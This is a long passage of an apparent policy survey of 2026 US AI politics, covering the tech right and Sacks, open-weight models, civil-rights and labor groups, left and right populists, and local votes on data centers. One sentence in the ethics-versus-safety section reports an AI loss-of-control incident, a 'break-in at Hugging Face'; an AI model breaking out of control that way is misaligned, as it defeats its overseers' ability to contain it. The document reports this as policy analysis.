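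Sacks lost little influence at first after leaving office. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered a 90-day government review before the release of frontier models. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long, and Trump weakened the plan. In June, Sacks told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Amodei gives a similar estimate of the lead but concludes that America should use part of it to work on safety. A 90-day review is also less of a setback than it sounds, because the company can train its next model while customers wait.

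Then in June, an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that AI executives who had backed deregulation complained that Trump's improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. This was a serious failure of the camp's first step, because allies in the White House can block a rule but can't guarantee that the president won't improvise one. Companies also had no statute setting out in advance what the government expected.

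Control of AI policy inside the White House also shifted. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, coordinated the agencies that deal with AI for eight months and that her departure left a gap. In September Trump announced that he would appoint a new AI czar. Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Sacks's podcast co-hosts, was mentioned as a candidate, but Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Clayton will lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI. Clayton's department focuses on threats, but his appointment alone doesn't show that Trump wants stricter rules.

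### Should companies publish their models' weights?

Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, so start-ups can build products without paying a frontier lab or depending on its goodwill. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that open models increase competition and transparency. The June shutdown added another argument for open models, because no company or government can remotely switch off a model that runs on a user's own computers.

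For the same reason, a developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The accelerationists' preferred remedy, punishing misuse, works poorly here because the developer can't see who is using the model and the culprit may live abroad.

China hawks object to open models for a separate reason. Hausenloy says China has strong technical talent but less computing power than the United States, so a published American model helps its engineers make up the shortfall. Meta kept publishing models after reports that China's military had used them. The objection has weakened as Chinese companies have released strong open models, which start-ups around the world would build on if American companies stopped publishing theirs. It would become stronger again if an American company published a model far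 better than anything China had.

How much a restriction on open models would achieve depends on the danger. For hacking, a delay of even a few months is useful because defenders can fix the flaws that a new model finds. A model that helps someone design a pathogen has no quick fix, so a short delay helps less and a mistaken release does more harm. This favors testing models for a few specific dangers before companies publish the weights, and leaving those that pass unrestricted. A ban on all open models above some size would cost start-ups more and stop many harmless releases.

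### Which investors benefit?

Investors have different interests. A venture firm with stakes in dozens of start-ups wants cheap models and little liability for the people who build on them. An early investor in a frontier lab may gain from costly rules that keep newcomers out. Nvidia wants to sell as many chips as it can and has lobbied against export controls. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of the AI safety movement, invested in Anthropic. Despite its manifesto, a16z invested in Safe Superintelligence.

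Andreessen may well believe what he writes, but Little Tech's policies do suit venture capitalists. Karpf (2024) points out in *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that a16z had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into the crypto industry's Fairshake. Mike Masnick of Techdirt notes that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, a large technology company (Masnick and Bode). The agenda also includes a complaint that regulators stop big companies from buying start-ups. Such sales enrich venture investors but remove the competitors that Little Tech is supposed to protect.

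The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence, accuses Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering federal policy to benefit the industry while he had extensive AI and crypto investments.

Perault replied in an interview with Lawfare that a16z wants no "special favors" for small companies, only rules that let them compete. He spent more than eight years at Meta and says compliance costs affect a company of that size very differently than a small one. Andreessen would add that markets serve everyone through self-interest. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. The estimate is a good answer to the complaint that investors get rich, but not to the complaint about safety, because it measures how people share the gains from technology, not who bears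 the harm from an accident.

White House spokesman Kush Desai also defended the arrangement, telling Basu that Trump's open communication with technology leaders is a major reason America's lead has grown.

### A harder line and a softer one

Alarm about AI rose in September, and the politicians and investors closest to Trump hardened their position. Sacks said developers were responsible for making AI safe and that the fear was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump phoned in to the *All-In* summit and called talk of catastrophe a "hoax". According to Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, the administration usually defended its position by arguing that frontier labs could police themselves. That argument was awkward to maintain that month, when the heads of several of those labs asked for a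 slowdown. Basu reports that people inside the labs fear safety warnings will sound like opposition to Trump, which would make any bipartisan law harder to pass.

Free-market analysts have become more open to federal AI legislation. After Democrats won Congress in November, Londono (2026) argued for Cato in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that lawmakers who want heavy regulation still face a presidential veto, which leaves room for a light law that deals with "core concerns". This position is partly tactical, since a modest law may be the best way to prevent a strict one. But Londono also accepts that Congress should do something, and start-ups have always wanted a federal standard.

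Leicht had warned both sides in late 2025 that a longer fight would help neither. He argued that if the tech right lost its influence, populists who understood the technology less well would probably replace it, and safety advocates would find them harder to work with. He may be too pessimistic, since several populists have taken catastrophic risk more seriously than Sacks has. But he was right that the tech right's most dangerous opponents would be politicians with popular support.

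## Civil-rights, labor and accountability groups

Like the start-up investors, accountability groups complain that a few large companies dominate AI, but they worry mainly about the people it is used on. The camp includes civil-rights organizations, unions, consumer advocates, the AI Now Institute and researchers such as Timnit Gebru. They think AI's main harms are already happening and fall hardest on people with little power to object. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write in *Artificial Power* that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". For example, a bank, employer or immigration agency chooses the software it uses to judge people, who may not know the software exists.

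Brennan and colleagues at AI Now trace these harms to concentrated corporate power. The industry prefers to improve AI by making models bigger, which requires data, chips and money that a handful of companies already control.

### From biased software to corporate power

The camp's research tradition developed in the 2010s, when researchers began to measure bias in software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That year Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool because it was biased against women.

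In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how sick they were. Less money went to Black patients' care, so the algorithm ranked them below equally sick white patients. Obermeyer's team then worked with the algorithm's maker on a version that also predicted health, which removed 84% of the bias.

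Engineers can repair some biased systems once outsiders can examine them. Researchers inside the companies had less freedom. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models, though Google called her departure a resignation. She later founded an independent institute.

By 2025 AI Now had moved on from asking whether a particular system was fair. Brennan and colleagues ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, and they say their argument holds "whether or not the technology even works well". That was prudent, because some of their claims about AI's weaknesses now look wrong. In June 2025 they wrote that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon. A year later, in *AI and the American Dream*, Myers West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that AI companies' revenues were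 growing quickly, though at subsidized prices.

Myers West's testimony was mainly about debt. Large technology companies issued $121 billion in new debt in 2025, and some data-center deals use separate legal entities that keep the borrowing off the companies' balance sheets. AI companies also invest in and buy from each other. If OpenAI couldn't pay for the more than $1 trillion in deals it has made, its suppliers would suffer too, and Myers West fears that taxpayers would have to rescue the industry. In November, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) called a bill to speed up data-center construction a "backdoor bailout". The institute also published research on nursing apps in 2026 and a guide for local governments that want to limit data centers.

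Myers West expects the public to lose whether the AI boom collapses or succeeds, which makes the theory hard to refute. Concentration also explains some harms better than others. The hospital algorithm, for example, was biased because its designers had it predict the wrong thing, a mistake that competing vendors could also have made.

### The levers and their results

| Lever | How it should work | What it depends on |
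|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination and consumer law | Agencies and courts apply existing bans on unfair treatment and deception to automated decisions | People find out that software judged them, and agencies have the staff to act |
| Lawsuits and liability | Damages make a dangerous product cost more than a safer one | Victims can afford to sue and can prove what caused the harm |
| Antitrust | Courts break up or restrict companies that control chips, cloud computing and models | Judges act before the market has moved on |
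| Collective bargaining | Workers refuse to work until employers accept limits on AI | The workers have a union and are hard to replace |
| State and local rules on automated decisions | Employers and others must give notice, commission audits or offer an appeal | Regulators check, and Congress leaves the rules in place |

AI Now used to concentrate on government policy. Its co-director Amba Kak now thinks these efforts will fail unless ordinary people build power of their own, according to AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*. The consultation on Trump's AI plan helps explain why. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analyzed the 10,068 published comments and found that industry stressed innovation, competitiveness and preemption, while civil society stressed equity and accountability. The final plan was much closer to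 what industry wanted. The paper counted JPMorgan Chase and trade associations as civil society, so it probably understates the gap between the two groups.

New York City's Local Law 144, a test of rules on automated decisions, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish the results. Tran treats the law as a model for the skeptics' agenda. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge that for themselves, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they judged correctly.

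Lawsuits have done more for some victims. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle cases over teenagers' suicides and mental-health harms. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter to Congress with more than 100 signers, cites the settlement as evidence that chatbots harm children. A settlement compensates families and warns other companies, but it doesn't produce a verdict that other families can rely on.

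Antitrust lawsuits have disappointed this camp. When Brennan and colleagues wrote, courts had found that Google illegally monopolized search and advertising technology, and the Justice Department was asking a judge to make it sell the Chrome browser. In September 2025 the judge refused, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine. He instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. Two months later, the Federal Trade Commission lost its case against Meta. Tran wants Congress to go further and separate the ownership of chips, clouds and models, much as it once made railroads give up their coal businesses.

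Collective bargaining has produced the clearest success. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. Studios must also disclose when any material they give writers was generated by AI. The union can enforce these terms through arbitration, without waiting for Congress or a regulator.

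But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Other workers would need a law such as the No Robot Bosses Act, which would forbid employers to rely primarily on automated systems for decisions about their workers. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office argues for the bill by describing a 63-year-old Army veteran who learned from an automated email in 2021 that he had lost his delivery job. When he appealed, he received more automated emails. The bill remains a proposal, and Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) argue in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* that recent policy has weakened labor protections. Brennan and colleagues hope that unions will eventually influence what the technology industry builds as well as how employers use it, though the writers' contract falls far short of that.

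### Does fear of extinction distract from present harm?

Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to the 2023 pause letter within days. They objected that it focused on imagined futures and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and holding them accountable for the results.

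*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the complaints on each side. Ethics researchers say that the safety community is a narrow elite with more money and better access to government, and that its warnings help companies advertise how powerful their products are. Safety researchers say their critics mock the danger without refuting it, and worry that working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The dispute was so bitter that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and did not name the people they thanked for help.

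Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give a fuller version of the distraction argument for the European group AlgorithmWatch. They accept that long-term risks matter but object to a calculation common among people who fear extinction, in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs any injustice today. They add that the probabilities are personal guesses and that respect for human rights can't be traded off in this way.

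These are good objections to the calculation, but the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on it, because the lives of people alive now are reason enough.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people, on whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

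*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far, because someone reading headlines can easily worry about two things, whereas a foundation has a fixed budget and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

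There is less evidence about institutions. Müller and Spielkamp cite the $336 million Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. That money displaces work on discrimination only if the donor would otherwise have funded it, and Open Philanthropy's other large causes were global health and farm animals. Companies might also exploit talk of extinction to attract investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success increased both investment and fear.

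Müller and Spielkamp have better evidence of unequal access. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's AI forums. But neither side has gotten Congress to pass a comprehensive law. California's legislature passed both SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots in 2025, so lawmakers can address both kinds of risk in one session.

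Crowding out seems more likely at expert meetings. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told AI researchers in a keynote that they were having the wrong nightmares. When someone objected that everyone already knew about problems like chatbot addiction, Tufekci replied that the discussions were always about "mass unemployment versus human extinction", according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*.

### What "ethics" and "safety" hide

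Bristow and colleagues argue that both labels are misleading. Protecting future generations is itself an ethical position, and a person arrested because of a faulty face match has a safety problem. "Short-term" also poorly describes discrimination, which will last a long time. Both groups think technology companies take responsibility too lightly, and they support many of the same policies.

The labels do reflect two disagreements. Safety researchers tend to see AI beyond human control as a serious possibility, while ethics researchers have mostly considered it negligible. Safety researchers also tend to judge a policy by how many people it would protect, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off.

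The first disagreement has narrowed a little, because loss of control has now happened, in the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Now Institute reported in November that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Her objection is narrower than calling the whole subject a distraction. The break-in injured nobody, so it is still weak evidence for the extinction claims.

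AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations across 6,442 conference papers stayed within one field. But the study sorted researchers by keywords, and just over half of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the division may be less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests.

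In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify more than 3,500 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treated the other field. The model labeled 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't separate refusal from having no reason to mention the other field. For example, a paper on measuring bias in loan decisions doesn't need to discuss superintelligence. The count does show that open hostility between the two fields is rare in papers. Kasirzadeh is also affiliated with Google DeepMind.

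### Joint letters and continuing disputes

Lobbying has brought the two sides closer than research has. In spring 2026, the AFL-CIO and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights joined Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that campaign for AI safety laws, in asking Congress to protect workers from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, signed later, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signers wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" for the states. Signing takes little effort, but three years earlier, critics had accused the pause letter of ignoring harms to workers.

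There is more disagreement about working with the labs. Brennan and colleagues propose a "zero trust" policy under which companies would never evaluate themselves. People who hold this view see the evaluators embedded at Anthropic as part of the problem. Safety reformers answer that nobody can inspect a frontier model without the company's cooperation, at least until the law compels it. Not all unions avoid working with AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers signed both letters to Congress, yet in 2025 it started a $23 million program with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI.

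A federal deal on frontier models could also divide accountability groups from the safety camp. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI within two years may be willing to trade state laws for national testing rules, but accountability groups would bear most of the losses. The Economic Policy Institute pointed out that the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws also covered automated decision systems. The Check My Ads letter warns that the 2026 bill threatens Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people from unauthorized AI copies of their voices. Its signers approve of some of the bill's rules for frontier developers but say Congress "should not have to buy them" by blocking state regulation. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI's catastrophic risks, also signed, so at least part of the safety camp rejects the trade.

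Competition policy may be the hardest issue to settle. Antitrust lawyers would like many companies to be able to build frontier models, while safety reformers see more labs as more to inspect and a faster race. Both would object to a single company controlling superintelligence, but only the antitrust lawyers would welcome a regulator breaking up the largest labs.

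## Populists of the left and right

Populists share the accountability groups' complaint about corporate power but appeal directly to voters. They argue that a few rich people control AI while everyone else faces lost jobs, higher electricity bills and harm to children. A populist can think AI is a bubble or a threat to humanity, so the movement attracts people who agree on little else. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna held an event at Stanford called "Who Controls the Future of AI: Oligarchs or the People?", according to The Next Web (2026).

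### Sanders's plans to pause AI and own half of it

Sanders had written two other AI bills before his September proposal to ban superintelligence. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction nationwide. In his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), he objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. Ocasio-Cortez spoke about surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills. She introduced the House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

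The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Construction and upgrades could resume only after Congress had expressly ended the halt and passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before their release
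- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public
- stop new data centers from raising consumers' bills or harming the environment
- let affected communities approve or reject a data center
- deny data centers subsidies and make them create union jobs

The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, so companies couldn't easily escape it by building abroad.

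These conditions turn a dispute about data centers into leverage over nearly all of AI policy. But Congress would judge whether its own laws met them. A weak law could end the halt early, while a divided Congress could leave it in place for years. The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). The bill's supporters outside Congress include the progressive group Demand Progress and the environmentalist Rachel Carson Council.

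Sanders's other bill, from June, would give the public half of each of the largest AI companies. Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* explains that companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in shares equal to half their equity. The shares would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, which would pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for every American. An independent commission would manage the fund, and the public would gain direct influence over the companies' decisions. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the tax is justified because AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity."

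The arithmetic works, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. But the $7 trillion depends on what investors will pay for AI shares, and they might pay less for companies that the government half owns. The fund also conflicts with the rest of Sanders's program, because giving everyone a yearly payment that depends on the value of AI companies gives voters a financial reason to oppose a pause in data centers or a ban on superintelligence. Sanders would presumably answer that the public could use the votes that come with its shares to slow the companies down.

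### Three camps on the right

*How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in The American Conservative, a magazine close to the populist right, describes three camps on the Republican side. The skeptics, who tend to be religious or populist, fear for workers, families and local communities. They include Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, form the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to the White House. Most elected Republicans belong to a business-minded middle that dislikes regulation but could change its mind. This group usually sides with the techno-optimists and offers the skeptics minor concessions.

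On data centers, politicians in the middle ask companies to pay extra for power or generate their own, and they praise local control without voting for restrictions. This compromise could weaken the populists by addressing complaints about electricity bills, which worry far more people than superintelligence does.

The skeptics fear for workers because many of them saw globalization close factories while politicians promised that everyone would gain, and they expect AI to harm more people in the same way. Steve Bannon, Trump's first-term strategist, argues that wealthy technologists will use AI to impose "technofeudalism", in which ordinary people depend on the owners of the machines as serfs depended on lords.

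Religious conservatives add an argument about human dignity. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a letter on Catholic teaching that warns of the dangers of AI and technology more generally, was popular with the skeptics. Leo had told the cardinals in 2025 that he chose his name partly because AI raises new questions about work and justice, as the industrial revolution did for Leo XIII. Catholic social teaching defends both unions and private property, so it gives conservatives a way to criticize AI companies without becoming socialists. It also treats work as part of a good life, so someone who shares that belief won't see a $1,000 check as a fair exchange for a job.

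Brad Littlejohn advises the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group that works on AI policy. He told The American Conservative that AI is "already inflicting clear harms on the children, workers, and communities in its path."

Right-wing populists have a harder job than Sanders because their own party is in the White House. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, predicted in 2025 that Democrats would gain more from running against AI. Republicans had welcomed technology executives and promoted their construction projects, so voters would doubt them if they turned against the industry. The jobs most at risk are also junior office jobs in cities, where more Democrats live. Leicht thought Republicans could instead argue that AI replaces some office workers but creates work for electricians and builders. That argument is harder to make in towns where voters don't want a data center.

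### Where the two wings disagree

| Issue | Left populists | Right populists |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Laws against displacement, shared wealth, union labor | Fear of displacement but few firm proposals |
| Children and chatbots | Rules and liability for companies | Limits on minors' access |
| Public ownership | Half the shares, with votes | Divided |
| Data centers | A national halt | Restrictions, mainly through states and towns |

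Saunders finds in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* that the anti-AI wings of the two parties attack the same target but would govern differently. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, tried to stop mergers, while Hawley has concentrated on Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The left is also divided between Sanders, who focuses first on workers who may lose their jobs, and antitrust lawyers, who focus first on monopoly.

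The two wings agree most about protecting children. In October 2025 Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and make them verify users' ages. Parents of teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots had testified to Congress the month before. Protecting children is popular in both parties and doesn't require the two wings to agree about capitalism. But age checks would also make adults identify themselves before using a chatbot, which worries civil-liberties groups on the left and libertarians on the right. A ban for minors would not address job losses or who owns the companies, so an industry under pressure might accept one to avoid stricter rules.

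The two wings disagree more about jobs. Both fear mass displacement, but Sanders would respond with taxes, unions and public ownership, which most Republicans have opposed throughout their careers. The American Conservative concedes that the right's labor proposals are often vague, because the subject is uncomfortable for any Republican. In *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, Leicht argues that the underlying problem is that the conservative coalition wants both faster technology and secure jobs but can't have both in the long run.

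Some politicians on both the left and the right support public ownership of AI companies. Trump has proposed that the government take stakes in them, though the White House hasn't said how large the stakes should be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly supports a sovereign wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the shares for Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders goes much further because he wants the government to have control as well as income. He had no cosponsors when he introduced his bill, so even on the left the idea is still mostly his.

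### Turning unease into votes

The populist theory of change starts from the fact that many people are uneasy about AI but few vote on it. Campaigners need something nearby to oppose, such as a planned data center, and a decision residents can influence, such as a rezoning. If enough towns reject these projects, ambitious politicians will notice, and donations from AI companies may begin to lose candidates more votes than they gain them. Groups such as Guardrails Alliance work on making those donations a liability. Populists expect legislators to then support national rules they would once have ignored.

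The American Conservative reports that, in polls, majorities of Americans expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, think its risks outweigh its benefits, and support regulating it. Conservatives are a little more favorable to AI than liberals in some surveys, but there is almost no difference in others.

The party split depends on the question asked. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. But when Pew asked how far people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust. Many people probably had the current president in mind, so Democrats could become more trusting, and Republicans less, under a Democratic president.

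Unease about AI also doesn't make it a priority. Saunders cites a Pew survey in which AI ranked well below inflation, immigration, health care, abortion and crime. "Big Tech" may also be a poor target. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include technology companies, argues that Democrats lost votes by attacking an industry whose products people like. It cites a November 2025 poll by David Shor, a Democratic analyst, in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favorability (the share of favorable views minus the share of unfavorable ones) of +34, while "Big Tech" scored -2.

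Campaigns against data centers avoid both problems. A family that uses ChatGPT every day can still oppose a data center next door, since the service works just as well if the building is somewhere else. Campaigners can also present the issue as one of electricity prices, which voters already care about.

### Power, water and land

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. A utility may build power lines and plants for them and spread part of the cost over all its customers. Their demand can also raise the market price of power when supply is short. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Illinois, and holds auctions to pay power plants to be available. Its independent monitor estimated that data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of a single auction. But a large new customer can lower bills where the grid has spare capacity,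 because it helps pay the fixed costs. The effect depends on the local grid and on the rates regulators set for data centers.

Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water, which can strain a small town's supply even if their national water use is modest. Residents also object to noise from cooling systems and generators and to the loss of farmland. The moratorium bill cites a Meta project in Louisiana that it describes as being the size of Manhattan and using three times as much electricity as New Orleans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that supporters point to property taxes, construction jobs and new infrastructure.

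Some of this opposition is much older than the AI boom. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces it to Black environmental groups, including those in Memphis that fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Rural conservatives who want to keep their town small also oppose data centers, though they don't think of this as environmental justice.

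*Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) cites researchers affiliated with the University of Virginia who found more than 300 local data center moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November. Of the moratoriums the researchers reviewed, local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The most common length is a year, and officials often say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water and energy. According to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, New York has passed a statewide moratorium and fourteen other states have considered restrictions.

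### What voters decided in November

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Voters in Sunbury banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, which could threaten Amazon's planned $2 billion project.

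Reports of the results give different totals because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 33 | Restrictions that had passed or were leading late on election night |
| 38 | Places that voted on November 3 |
| 40 of 41 | Measures that went against data centers on November 3 |
| 46 of 47 | Measures that went against data centers from January to November 13 |

The election-night figure comes from a tracking website cited in Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026), and it probably explains reports of "more than 30" localities. There were fewer places than measures because Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four separate rezonings. Voters in all but one of the 38 places opposed data centers, so the most accurate summary is 40 measures in 37 places. The election site Ballotpedia had counted 38 measures in September, but that count covered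 the whole year and 35 places.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which voted 325 to 105 against tougher reviews of large projects. The town council had already approved land for a multibillion-dollar data center, which the measure wouldn't have affected. The mayor disputes that the vote was simply about data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

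The 40-out-of-41 result exaggerates how united the country is. By September, residents' petitions had put 31 of that year's 38 measures on the ballot, so most votes took place where opponents were already organized. Nine of the November measures were only advisory. A Bowling Green State University poll is a better guide to wider opinion, at least in Ohio. It found in October that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a lobbying firm's tracker, reports that opponents still failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed to put a ban on large data centers in the state's constitution (Montminy, 2026). They plan to try again in 2027.

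The industry has since won a vote too. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. They were voting on how to finance the project, not whether to allow it. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, will hold votes later in December.

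### Have politicians followed?

Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his winning Senate campaign in Ohio and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Two weeks after the election, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on data centers, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). In March, only Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had been promoting a moratorium bill.

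Federal law, by contrast, now makes it easier to build power plants and other infrastructure. On December 3 Trump, who has called what data centers produce "LIQUID GOLD", signed the permitting bill that the AI Now Institute had opposed. But most data centers don't need federal permits, so Hunter expects states and towns to keep most of the power over where companies build them. That would let populists keep winning locally without the president's help.

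### Will companies just build somewhere else?

The country has almost 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so 300 moratoriums leave plenty of places to build. Some will want the tax revenue, and a company that a suburb turns away may build in a poorer town that bargains less well. In that case the campaigns would decide who lives next to data centers but have little effect on how many there are.

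Opponents reply that residents of a town that rejects a data center get what they voted for, even if it is built elsewhere. They also argue that good sites are scarcer than they seem, because a large data center needs a strong grid connection, which can take years to arrange. Each refusal therefore delays construction, and a statewide ban delays it more. Still, only a national halt would stop companies from moving projects elsewhere in the country, and they could respond by building abroad. Sanders's export ban is meant to prevent this, though it would also deny chips to allies whose laws differ from America's.

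### Can a zoning board govern an AI model?

A town can refuse a data center, but it can't make OpenAI test a model or stop an employer from using software to fire people. Companies will also keep training new models in existing data centers.

Populists can reply that local votes are only part of their strategy. Chips and power are the parts of AI that ordinary people can physically obstruct, and obstruction gives them something to trade. The moratorium bill makes that trade explicit by allowing construction in return for federal approval of AI products. But voters and campaigners may want different things. A town that fears higher electricity bills may be satisfied when the company pays for its own power plant, which is roughly the deal that business-minded Republicans already offer. The campaign for model testing would then lose its best allies.

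### A movement that mostly says no

The American Conservative considers the lack of "a clear or coherent positive vision" a serious handicap for the right's skeptics, and expects the boosters' money and momentum to matter more. The criticism is fair, since the right has said much more about what AI threatens than about how displaced workers would live. It applies less to Sanders, whose fund is one of the most ambitious economic proposals about AI.

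Populists of the left and right can block a data center without agreeing on a shared program. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, sees their opposition as a way to unite red and blue, rural and urban communities. The same alliance helped defeat a ban on state AI laws in 2025. But to write a law on jobs or ownership, the two wings would have to settle questions they can now avoid, including whether the government or the market should decide what happens to the profits from AI.

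## The ordinary-technology view and the factual disagreements between camps

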